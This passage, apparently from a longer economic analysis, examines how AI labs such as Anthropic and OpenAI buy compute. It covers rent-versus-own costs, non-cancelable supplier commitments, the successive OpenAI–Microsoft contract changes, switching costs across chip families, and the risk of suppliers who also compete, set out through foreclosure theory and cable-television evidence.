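Unlike Dropbox, a lab has to guess how much capacity it will need. Suppose it will need one gigawatt next year if demand for AI is strong, but only 60% of that if demand is weak. Renting compute at short notice would cost $40 billion per gigawatt in a strong year and $10 billion in a weak one. A lab that owns a gigawatt spends $11.7 billion in either case, while a lab that rents at short notice spends $40 billion in a strong year and $6 billion in a weak one.

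Renting at short notice costs less on average only if the chance of a weak year is above 83%. That threshold would fall to 60% if the rent in a strong year were $20 billion, and to 37% if it were $15 billion. Renting at short notice was therefore poor value at 2026 prices, but it quickly becomes better value as rents fall.

Owners have one advantage over take-or-pay tenants in this example, because in a weak year an owner could rent out the idle 40% of the site for $4 billion, which lifts the first threshold to 94%. A tenant can do that only if its contract allows it. But this income is smallest in the years when the owner needs it, because everybody else has idle machines too.

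Contracts for power and buildings bind a lab for much longer, up to 20 years in Anthropic's case, but they cover less of the spending. In the example, the building and electricity together cost $2.9 billion a year, a quarter of the total, while the chips cost two-thirds. Anthropic commits to sites early and chooses chips late, so it can delay the decision on most of its spending. A lab that signed for both at once would have to predict which chips will be best, as well as how much compute it will need.

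The long contracts still carry a risk that a five-year chip lease does not. A site that suits today's racks may need new cooling and wiring for those of 2035, and the tenant may have to pay for the conversion or pay rent on a building it can't use well. A site far from cities and fiber lines may be good for training models but poor for answering users quickly. An owner could sell such a site, but a tenant would have to find someone to take over the lease.

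### Fixed payments and customers who can leave

Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, about 160% of its $4.6 billion in revenue, according to TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion, or 55% of its $16.3 billion in revenue. The percentage fell because revenue grew much faster than spending.

The improvement did not last through the year. The half-year totals imply that compute cost about 72% of revenue in the first quarter, and Dina gives 48% for the second and 58% for the third. The research firm Sacra reports the same change as a drop in revenue per dollar of compute, from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third. Anthropic expects to replace the expensive short-term compute as its dedicated sites open, so part of the increase should be temporary.

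Revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to 吕. 吕 also puts Anthropic's minimum payments in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, at about $69.8 billion as of the November 2 filing, already more than the $67.8 billion in revenue it would bring in over a year at the third quarter's pace. The table shows what share of revenue those payments would take at different growth rates.

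| Change in revenue each quarter | Revenue over the 12 months | Minimum payments as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fall | $52.5 billion | 133% |
| No change | $67.8 billion | 103% |
| 10% rise | $86.6 billion | 81% |
| 27% rise | $127.7 billion | 55% |
| 47% rise, as in the third quarter | $194.6 billion | 36% |

Anthropic has to keep growing by about 27% a quarter just to return to the ratio of early 2026. The required rate is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic also buys compute on short notice beyond these minimums. Price cuts would have the same effect as losing customers. If competition forced Anthropic to charge 30% less for the same work, its revenue would fall 30% while its compute bill stayed the same.

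Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, quotes the company's warning that its revenue is "primarily consumption-based". At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than a sixth of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers within a year.

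Some customers have looked for savings. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites an AI consultant who said a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models is "existential". That was in June, and Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in the next quarter. Rijo reports that existing customers spent about nine times as much in September as a year earlier.

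By the autumn, the backlash had not stopped Anthropic's growth. But customers who were free to multiply their spending within a year could cut it just as fast. Anthropic has responded by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel. In effect, these customers make a take-or-pay promise as Anthropic did, and they take on some of the risk it accepted from its suppliers.

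Owning the data centers would not close this gap. An owner that borrowed to build them has fixed payments too, and one that paid cash is left with idle machines in a slump. Paying cash is safer, since a lab without debts can't default on them. But Anthropic's operations brought in only $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, about a seventh of the cost of one gigawatt.

In a slump, a lab can stop some of its own research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to developing models. Cutting research would free machines, but it would free money only if the lab could rent them to somebody else or let short contracts run out.

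### Is there too little compute or too much?

Anthropic is hurrying because customers are waiting for more compute. According to The Information, it has pressed its partners to speed up their sites because every server it can switch on sooner "could be wildly profitable". In the first half, its revenue was $16.3 billion and the compute that served customers cost less than $3 billion, so each dollar spent on that compute brought in more than five dollars of revenue. Even at three times the usual price, the compute would have earned back its cost, as long as customers were waiting to use it.

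That calculation uses an average, and the next server will probably earn less. It also leaves out the compute used for research, without which customers would soon leave for a better model. Counting all of Anthropic's compute, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected about $42 million of yearly revenue per megawatt in the second quarter. A megawatt costs its owner $11.7 million a year in the example, while renting one at short notice costs $40 million. Renting at short notice was therefore worthwhile only as a stopgap, but a site that opened a year early could earn its owner or long-term tenant up to $30 billion per gigawatt.

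Kshirsagar and Chen see the same spending as a possible bubble. They start from the consulting firm Bain's estimate that by 2030 AI companies will fall $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need. They raise that estimate to more than $1.5 trillion because they think chips wear out or go out of date much sooner than the companies assume. In the cost model, shortening a chip's life from five years to three raises its yearly cost by 54% at an interest rate of 9%.

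They also doubt that a crash would leave much that newcomers could use. After the telecom crash of 2001, newcomers could buy fiber cables cheaply and use them for decades, whereas surplus AI chips would be outdated before a new company could build a business on them. This is a good argument about chips, but it doesn't apply to the third of the spending in the example that goes to buildings, transformers and grid connections. These last for decades, and a lab that survived a crash could rent them cheaply and install newer chips.

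Events since October 2025 have weakened part of their case. They increasingly doubted that more compute would keep improving models, and they expected competitors to catch up cheaply. Revenue from frontier models has since multiplied. Rijo reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told investors its models might "imminently" meet the company's own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The paper's estimate of a very short chip life is also hard to reconcile with the price of the H100. Its central worry, that total spending could exceed total revenue, does not depend on either point.

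Early signs of a server surplus appeared in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, published in late November, describes a sudden excess of Nvidia servers in the preceding weeks. Rental prices from the same period are mixed. The B300 fell 5.7% in a week, while the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour and two older chips also gained. A week of prices is too little to establish a trend, but a long decline in rental prices would change this section's calculations more than any plausible change in interest rates.

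Falling rents would hurt some labs more than others. If short-term rents fell to $10 billion per gigawatt, a lab that rented half of its compute on short contracts could renew that half for less than the cost of owning. A lab with only long leases would keep paying the old price while its competitors' costs dropped. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with long leases, so as its dedicated sites open, it will gain less from falling prices.

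## Does a company that rents lose its bargaining power?

A long lease fixes the rent, but the lab and its supplier still bargain over whatever the contract leaves open, and over everything when the lease ends. If the hold-up theory is right, a lab that has built its work around one supplier should do badly in those talks. The longest test is OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft for more than five years, and the two companies published the outline of each new deal.

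### OpenAI and Microsoft from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where the two companies would develop new supercomputers together (Microsoft, 2019). Both took the kind of risk that Klein, Crawford and Alchian described, because OpenAI's software would suit Azure better than any other cloud, and Microsoft would own very large machines designed for a customer with little revenue.

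The companies loosened these terms three times in 15 months. The table combines the announcements by Microsoft (2025) in January 2025, OpenAI (2025) in October 2025 and Microsoft in April 2026. The API lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software.

| Date | Who could supply new compute | Where OpenAI could sell | What else the deal included |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft | Microsoft is the "preferred partner" | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
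| January 2025 | Others, if Microsoft declines first | API on Azure only | OpenAI makes a "new, large Azure commitment" |
| October 2025 | Anyone | API on Azure only, some other products on any cloud | OpenAI agrees to buy $250 billion more of Azure services; Microsoft backs its change of corporate form |
| April 2026 | Anyone | Any cloud, normally Azure first | Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a revenue share; OpenAI's payments to Microsoft get a cap |

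Before 2025, the terms had moved in Microsoft's favor. Microsoft began as a preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, and by January 2025 OpenAI's API ran only on Azure. Microsoft also put more money in, and its investment had reached $13 billion by April 2026 (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). OpenAI was therefore probably selling exclusivity to raise money that it could not easily have found elsewhere, although the change looks like hold-up, where a supplier exploits a customer's dependence to get better terms.

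In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity with a right of first refusal. Under such a right, OpenAI can look for another supplier, but Microsoft may take the business first, usually on the same terms. This is weaker than exclusivity, but it still discourages competitors. Suppose Oracle spends months designing a site and offers it for $12 billion a year. If that price is good for a supplier, Microsoft can take the deal. Oracle wins mainly when Microsoft thinks the price is too low, so Oracle has less reason to offer a low price.

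Microsoft also had to approve OpenAI's plan to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI could pursue the $500 billion Stargate plan, and Microsoft did not have to finance everything OpenAI wanted. Microsoft kept the more profitable part of its exclusivity, because other companies still used OpenAI's models through Azure. The right of first refusal did not keep competitors out for long. OpenAI agreed that summer to run some of its services on Google's cloud, and its contract with Oracle for more than $300 billion followed in the autumn.

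In October 2025, OpenAI got out of the right of first refusal by promising to spend $250 billion on Azure. It gets computing for the money and would have needed much of it anyway, so the cost of the deal is whatever OpenAI pays above the price of the best alternative. If Azure is 5% more expensive, that is $12.5 billion over the life of the contract. If rents elsewhere fall by 30% soon after signing and Azure's price stays the same, it could reach $75 billion.

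The $250 billion may also have paid for Microsoft's support for OpenAI's plan to reorganize as a for-profit company, which was part of the same agreement. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Some of Microsoft's leverage therefore came from being an investor and would have existed even if OpenAI had owned all the machines it used.

A deal with Amazon led to the next renegotiation between OpenAI and Microsoft. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI said it would use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Under the October terms, OpenAI's API still had to run on Azure, so Microsoft and OpenAI could disagree about whether Frontier counted as an API product. Foley reports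 that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. Two months later, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models.

In return, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, but the total is now capped. Under the previous agreement, those payments would have ended once an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work. So Microsoft gave up a chance of larger payments for a more certain income.

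Opinions differ on whether Microsoft or OpenAI did better. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, thinks both became less dependent on each other, but that Microsoft can now pick the best models while OpenAI "has to be the best of the best to attract cloud providers". However, OpenAI can now reach businesses that keep their data with Amazon or Google.

Because OpenAI depended on Microsoft, it had to offer purchases or money at each step toward more freedom, and its API stayed on Azure during years when Anthropic was selling Claude through Amazon's cloud. But OpenAI won back much of its freedom in 15 months, which a customer with no way out would not have done. Its revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (Garfinkle, 2026, *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*). By then Oracle, Google and Amazon all wanted its business,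 so it could refuse a bad offer from Microsoft. A lab that had grown more slowly might have found the same contract much harder to escape.

This evidence covers only the published terms. Hold-up could also mean a high hourly price for computing, and neither company has disclosed what OpenAI pays.

### What OpenAI paid Microsoft

The total bill is better known than the price. The blogger Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the *Financial Times* verified. The table's amounts come from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the shares in *OpenAI, adding it up*.

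| OpenAI's costs in 2025 | Total | Paid to Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue, mainly serving customers | $7.5 billion | $6.05 billion | 81% |
| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $10.59 billion | 55% |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $0.53 billion | 9% |
| General and administrative | $1.57 billion | $0.04 billion | 3% |
| All operating costs | $34 billion | $17.2 billion | About half |

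OpenAI paid Microsoft $1.32 for every dollar of revenue it earned. The 81% figure may overstate how much of its computing came from Azure, because the cost of revenue could include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales as well as rent for machines. The table is also weak evidence on whether Microsoft overcharged, since a lab that buys most of its compute from one company will have a bill like this even at a fair price.

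OpenAI spent more with Microsoft as the restrictions were lifted. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 30, 2026, including its share of OpenAI's sales. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion in the next three months. At that pace, OpenAI would need at least six years to use up its $250 billion commitment. The right to buy elsewhere gives OpenAI leverage when it negotiates for additional computing, but it has already promised Microsoft a great deal of business.

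### What makes it hard to leave

How hard it is to change suppliers depends first on the chips. To run a large model, engineers split its calculations over many chips that constantly exchange results. The best way to split them depends on how much memory each chip has and how fast the chips can communicate. A lab that moves from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs has to rewrite its most heavily used routines, divide the work differently, and check that the model still answers as well.

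A company that changes suppliers has far less work to do if the new supplier uses the same chips. OpenAI could add Oracle's data centers without learning to use a new kind of chip, because Oracle and Microsoft both use large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. Its agreement to use Amazon's Trainium chips requires more work but gives it more leverage, since Amazon can then compete with Nvidia as well as with Microsoft. Changing chips is easier for a finished model than for one still in training. A lab can copy a finished model to a few machines and test it there, whereas moving a training run partway through risks losing weeks of work.

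Stored data is a fairly small obstacle to switching providers. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about two terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could copy that in under three minutes. Moving 100 petabytes of training data over the same connection would take about three months, though a lab could use several connections at once. Even if the old provider charged five cents a gigabyte for the transfer, the bill would be $5 million, which is small next to a contract worth billions.

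Where customers keep their data matters more than where the lab keeps its own. A bank that keeps its records in Amazon's cloud may prefer a model that runs there, because then it doesn't have to approve another supplier or send its records elsewhere. For years, a bank that wanted OpenAI's API had to accept Azure too. A lab can copy its own files quickly but can't move its customers' files, so a restriction on where it may sell can limit it more than one on where it may compute.

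In a shortage, the biggest obstacle to switching suppliers is finding another one with capacity. At the late 2026 prices used above, one gigawatt costs about $14 billion a year on a five-year contract and $40 billion at short notice. A lab that lost a gigawatt and had to replace it immediately would pay $2.2 billion more every month. A supplier could ask for a large part of that difference when a contract comes up for renewal, even if all the lab's code would run elsewhere.

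The lab can protect itself by looking for replacements well before its contract ends. Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its bargaining power probably depends most on the options it has at least a year before a contract expires. If it had no replacement by the last month, it would have to choose between the supplier's price and the short-term market.

### Running on four kinds of chip

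Anthropic retains bargaining power because its models run on four families of chip and its scheduling software can shift work among them. It can therefore seriously consider offers from any of several suppliers when it negotiates for new capacity. OpenAI did not have this choice in 2019, because it would have had to rebuild much of its software to accept an offer of TPUs.

Engineers have to maintain a version of the most important routines for each family of chips, update them when the chips or the models change, and make sure that Claude behaves the same way on every family. In September 2025 Anthropic's engineers described three faults that had made Claude's answers worse. One was an error in the software that translates code into instructions for TPUs, and it could make the model discard the most probable next word. A company that uses a single kind of chip has fewer places to look for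 such an error.

Anthropic, quoted by Forlini, says the scheduling software took "years of significant investment", but it has not said how much it spent. If each additional family of chips needs 500 engineers who cost $1 million a year each, which is only a guess, it would add $500 million a year, or 1.3% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at its third-quarter pace. Adding the family would save money if the resulting competition lowered Anthropic's bill by more than that. For a lab that spent $1 billion a year on compute, the same team would cost half as much as the machines. Small labs therefore have little choice but to depend on one kind of chip.

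PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the benefit much higher, estimating that Anthropic's mix of suppliers makes serving its models three to four times cheaper at scale. The published accounts are compatible with a gap of that size. OpenAI's cost of revenue was 57% of its sales in 2025, and Anthropic's was about 15% in the first half of 2026, based on figures in Kahn. But the periods differ, a huge number of ChatGPT users pay nothing, and the two companies may classify their costs differently, so chips probably explain only part of the gap.

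OpenAI is also moving toward using several suppliers, with Trainium and a chip it developed with Broadcom. PitchBook expected that chip to enter production in the second half of 2026 and to bring no savings before 2027. A company can use several suppliers without owning a data center, although designing a chip requires a large investment of its own.

Using several suppliers also gives a company some protection against delays or failures at any one of them. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it has spread its compute so widely. The analyst also warns that contracted capacity may still lack power, permits or working machines. Having four families of chips would not help much in a general shortage, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the main processors for all of them.

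### Contracts that Anthropic cannot easily end

Portable software makes it easier to move work between suppliers, but the customer still owes what it committed to spend. Except for blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, Anthropic can end its minimum commitments to the three cloud companies only after a material breach that the supplier fails to remedy. A material breach is a serious failure to do what the supplier promised, such as not providing the agreed computing. Anthropic can't end a commitment because it finds a lower price elsewhere, or because a new chip is poor if the supplier still meets its obligations.

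Sean explains that Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. Amazon's minimum averages $11 billion a year. If Anthropic used only $8 billion of services in a year with that minimum, it could still owe the other $3 billion, subject to the contract's adjustments. Moving $3 billion of work from Amazon to Google would therefore not lower Anthropic's Amazon bill, and it would raise its Google bill unless Anthropic was also below its minimum there.

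Anthropic therefore has most of its leverage before it signs a contract. Afterward, it has leverage only over spending above the minimum. That leverage may be small for now, because its commitments far exceed its recent spending. As of the November 2 filing, its commitments for the year after September 2026 came to $69.8 billion, while its compute spending in the third quarter ran at an annual pace of about $39 billion.

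Anthropic's next chance to bargain over all the work covered by its contract minimums comes in the 2030s. Its contracts with Microsoft and Google both end around the middle of 2033, and its Amazon contract runs until April 2036. Anthropic could play Microsoft and Google against each other in 2032 if it still has the money and enough other suppliers, but it would also have to renew or replace two of its largest cloud contracts at about the same time.

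Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion renting Nvidia GPUs from SpaceXAI into 2029. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which should be in December 2026. Zinner reports that the fixed terms of the agreements end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

At full capacity, that compute would cost Anthropic about $37 billion a year, almost as much as its total spending on compute and infrastructure at the third quarter's pace. Either side can cancel, and that right most helps whichever side has better alternatives that year. If rents fall, Anthropic can threaten to leave and ask for a lower price. If compute remains scarce, SpaceXAI can threaten to cancel and ask for more, because another customer may be waiting.

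AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $671.5 billion in Anthropic compute contracts, and classifies $441.7 billion of that as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. It marks no other buyer's contracts as non-cancelable, but most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are unknown, so the data don't show that OpenAI is freer to cancel.

### Suppliers with one or two giant customers

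The suppliers depend on the labs. In the same count, OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion, which includes contracts that only set an upper limit. Oracle and Microsoft each have about $300 billion of that total. All of Oracle's share comes from OpenAI's Stargate deal, and most of Microsoft's comes from OpenAI's $250 billion commitment.

A lab has some protection if its host would struggle to replace it. Oracle could not quickly find another customer for the computing in OpenAI's contract, which averages roughly $60 billion a year if it runs for about five years. If OpenAI ran short of money, Oracle might do better to accept lower payments than to leave the machines idle. Similarly, the host in the earlier example accepted 75 in rent because the next-best tenant offered only 70.

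Microsoft can absorb a loss more easily, but it is also heavily exposed. OpenAI provided about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 30, 2026, more than Xbox did. An analysis reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%. OpenAI also accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders in early 2026, according to Foley. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, roughly two months of Microsoft's sales to OpenAI at the following quarter's rate, so Microsoft was also acting as a lender.

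Amazon has spread its risk more widely. Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion makes up about 19% of the $578 billion order backlog at Amazon's cloud business, according to Sean. Amazon also has large orders from OpenAI. Trouble at one lab would not necessarily affect the other, but a collapse in demand for AI would hurt both.

Microsoft has started to reduce its dependence on OpenAI by working to build its own models (Sweezy, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, 2026) and by signing Anthropic as a large customer. OpenAI's threat to leave is weaker if Microsoft can use the same machines for Anthropic or for itself. Oracle has become more dependent on OpenAI, at least for now. Microsoft declined to renew its contract to rent computing capacity from Oracle, and Oracle has been losing that business in recent months, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down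 Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). Unless Oracle finds new customers for that capacity, OpenAI will matter even more to it.

A lab benefits most from a supplier's dependence on it when the lab is in trouble and wants to pay less. But a lab that forced Oracle or Microsoft to accept less would probably find its next data center harder to finance, because lenders would have less trust in its commitments.

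## What can a supplier do when it is also an investor and a rival?

Oracle sells no frontier model of its own, so it gains nothing when OpenAI loses a customer. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI rent machines to Anthropic and also develop models that compete with Claude, so any of them might profit if Anthropic ran short of compute. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier harms a dependent rival by refusing supply, raising the price or worsening the service. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to want it to succeed.

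### When cutting off a customer pays

In the 1970s, Robert Bork and other lawyers and economists of the Chicago school argued that foreclosure rarely made business sense (reviewed in Riordan 2005). They reasoned that a supplier of something nobody else can offer can already collect the whole available profit through its price, so it gains nothing by turning away a good customer, even one that is also a rival. If the supplier buys one of its customers, they argued, it removes a double markup, which benefits the public.

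A cloud company's incentive to cut off a rival lab depends on how many of the lab's sales would move to its own AI model. Suppose the company earns a profit of $20 million a year by renting machines to a lab, which would lose $100 million in yearly sales without them. Suppose it also keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar its own model brings in. If a quarter of the lost sales moved to that model, the company would gain $15 million, less than the $20 million it gave up. If half moved, it would gain $30 million, and cutting off the lab would be profitable. The company earns more by keeping the lab as a customer if less than a third of the lost sales would move to its own model.

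A supplier that owns part of the lab shares the loss when the lab loses its machines. If the lab also keeps 60 cents per dollar of sales, it loses 60 in profit for every 100 in lost sales, and a supplier with a 10% stake bears 6 of that. The table shows the supplier's position in several cases.

| Situation | Gain to the supplier's own AI business | Lost profit from renting | Loss on its share in the lab | Result of cutting off the lab |
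|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the lab's lost sales move to the supplier | 15 | 20 | 0 | −5 |
| Half of them move | 30 | 20 | 0 | +10 |
| Half move, and the supplier owns 10% of the lab | 30 | 20 | 6 | +4 |
| Half move, and the supplier owns 20% of the lab | 30 | 20 | 12 | −2 |
| Half move, but the lab quickly replaces 60% of the machines | 12 | 20 | 0 | −8 |
| A quarter move, but another customer rents the machines for a profit of 18 | 15 | 2 | 0 | +13 |

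If half of the sales move, a stake protects the lab only if it exceeds about 17%. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each company can waive its cap.

The last two rows show why a shortage is dangerous for the lab. The lab can't find other machines then, but the supplier can rent its machines to somebody else or use them itself. When compute is plentiful, the lab can move and the supplier can't easily find another tenant. The Chicago argument depends on the lab's rent being hard to replace, which was not true in 2026.

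### Raising a rival's costs

A supplier can also harm a rival without refusing to serve it, by raising its costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compared this with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the money later. In a follow-up article, Salop and Scheffman (1987) argued that raising a competitor's costs is more credible because it can work even if the competitor stays in business.

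A company can buy more of a scarce input than it needs so that competitors have to pay more for the rest. This would suit a company like Google, which mostly uses its own TPUs and so would suffer less than other labs if Nvidia's GPUs became more expensive. But a company that expects demand to grow would also buy early and in bulk, so a large order is weak evidence of this strategy.

In the earlier example, suppose the supplier delivers a tenth of the machines late. The lab loses 10 of sales, and if a quarter of those move to the supplier, the supplier gains 1.5. If the lab pays only for what arrives, the supplier also loses 2 in rent, so the delay leaves it 0.5 worse off. But if the supplier repairs machines slowly, the lab loses the same sales, and the lab can't prove it, the rent stays the same and the supplier keeps the whole 1.5. A lab is therefore more exposed to poor service than to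 outright refusal, and needs contract terms on repairs and delivery dates that it can check.

Courts have dealt with similar conduct in other industries. *Exclusion and Antitrust* describes a 1983 case in which a court held AT&T liable for denying long-distance competitors equal access to its local telephone network. AT&T's customers could reach those competitors only through AT&T's wires.

Foreclosure, or cutting off a rival's supply, is harder to explain when the rival can buy from someone else, but *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) showed that it can still happen. Suppose two hosts each sell a block of compute for 100, and one of them merges with lab A and stops selling to lab B. The other host no longer has to compete for B's business and might charge 130. B then has to charge its customers more, and A wins some of them. However, the merged company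 could earn a quick profit by selling B a block for 125, which would push the price back down, so the strategy works only if the company refrains from such sales.

Hart and Tirole (1990) studied when foreclosure is the purpose of a merger and when it is only a consequence. In one version of their model, a supplier can't keep a promise to limit supply. Suppose a host supplies two labs that sell interchangeable services to the customers in the earlier example of double markups, where a single company would charge 60 and earn 1,600. Once one lab has signed a contract, the host can make more money by selling extra compute to the other. Both labs foresee this and pay the host less. They sell about 27 units each at a price of about 47, and the three companies together earn about 1,422. If the host buys one lab and refuses to supply the other, it earns the full 1,600 and customers pay 60.

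This theory matters less while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others compete with models that run on different companies' machines. It would matter more if one company hosted most of those models.

### What happened with sports channels

Most studies of vertical integration can't separate its benefits from the harm to rivals, because both happen at once. In *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets*, Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2018) tried to measure both in American pay television. Some cable companies owned regional sports channels, which show local teams' games. Satellite companies, which competed with cable, wanted to carry those channels too. The channels were expensive. In 2010 the Philadelphia channel cost distributors $2.85 a month per subscriber, while Fox News cost about $1.

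Crawford and colleagues collected data for 2000 to 2010 on what people watched, which service they bought and what distributors paid. They used it to estimate how households choose and how companies set prices and bargain. They then simulated a distributor's ownership of each of 26 sports channels under two sets of rules. Under American "program access rules", a cable company that owned a channel had to let its competitors carry it, though the rules had gaps.

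| Simulated effect of integration | Access rules enforced | Access rules not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Channels that rivals could no longer carry | 0 of 26 | 4 of 26 |
| Fees that rivals paid for the other 22 channels | Comparison level | 18% higher on average |
| Gain in total welfare per household per month | $0.43 | $0.38 to $0.39 |
| Change in satellite companies' surplus | −2.2% | −3.2% |

Households gained on average even without the rules, because an integrated cable company charged less and showed the channel to more subscribers. In the four markets where satellite companies lost the channel, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Satellite companies lost under both sets of rules. An AI lab is in their position, so it could lose even if customers gain on average.

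Refusing entirely to supply the sports channel to satellite companies was generally profitable only if the cable company could serve more than about 85% of the households in the area. A smaller company would have lost more in fees from the satellite companies than it gained from subscribers who switched to cable. This is the same calculation as in the example, with the sports channel in place of the machines.

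Crawford and colleagues also found that an integrated cable company counted only 79 cents of each dollar of its channel's profit when it set prices, while the channel fully counted what its owner would gain if a rival lost access. The two businesses coordinated better on excluding rivals than on helping each other, so a cloud division that seems to run separately from a model division may still protect it from rivals.

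The results are simulated using the lowest estimate of the channels' interest in foreclosure, so the number of refusals could be higher. The model also leaves out investment. A satellite company that lost a popular channel might spend less on improving its service for years. For an AI lab, falling behind like that could do more harm than paying a higher fee.

No AI company could expect to win close to 85% of Anthropic's customers, because OpenAI and others would take many of them. Higher prices are therefore more likely than a refusal to supply. Anthropic's current cloud contracts limit price increases for now, but the cost of its extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 still depends partly on pricing. An 18% increase on the low estimate of $125 billion would add $22.5 billion. That figure is rough, because Google is only one of the suppliers of that capacity and television fees are an imprecise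 guide to TPU prices.

### What Anthropic fears

Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". It also warned that they may "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements that "could inform their competitive strategies", as Forlini reports. A company that sells shares has good reason to list every serious risk, because investors may sue over one it left out. The warning shows that Anthropic considers the danger real, but it doesn't show that any of the three has done these things.

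A host can learn a lot about a customer without reading its files. Jing, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff member who worked on the agency's inquiry into AI companies, says this includes how the customer uses the host's machines, its training schedule, its model design choices and its research priorities. For example, if a lab keeps 100,000 chips busy on one job for three months, its host can estimate how much computation went into the next model and roughly when it will be ready. Orders for machines 12 to 18 months ahead also show how fast the lab expects to grow. Copying the model itself would take a different kind of access and would be theft.

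The cloud companies also control part of Anthropic's sales. Cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy software through their existing cloud accounts, brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 (about $7.8 billion), up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A cloud company could harm Anthropic by recommending its own model first to its customers, without restricting the computing power it rents to Anthropic. Anthropic would still depend on the clouds for these customers even if it leased all its data centers directly.

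### What the suppliers would lose

Collins compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment to each supplier with that supplier's revenue. The table combines this comparison with each supplier's stake in Anthropic.

| Supplier | Its competing models | Its stake in Anthropic | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Size not published; at most about $125 billion | 4.1% |
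| Amazon | Nova | $238.7 billion, by Amazon's own valuation | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | Models it is developing itself | Size not published | 2.1% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok | None that Anthropic's filing describes | 63% |

The upper limit for Google is the value of all the stakes its parent, Alphabet, holds in private companies, which Collins estimates at about 31% of Alphabet's revenue.

Amazon has the strongest reason to treat Anthropic well. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year, which would bring Amazon about $2.4 billion in annual operating profit at the 22% margin used in the earlier cost example. Amazon would lose about as much if its Anthropic stake fell 1% in value. A serious interruption of Claude's service would probably cut that value by far more, so Amazon's own AI business would have to gain tens of billions of dollars to make up for the loss.

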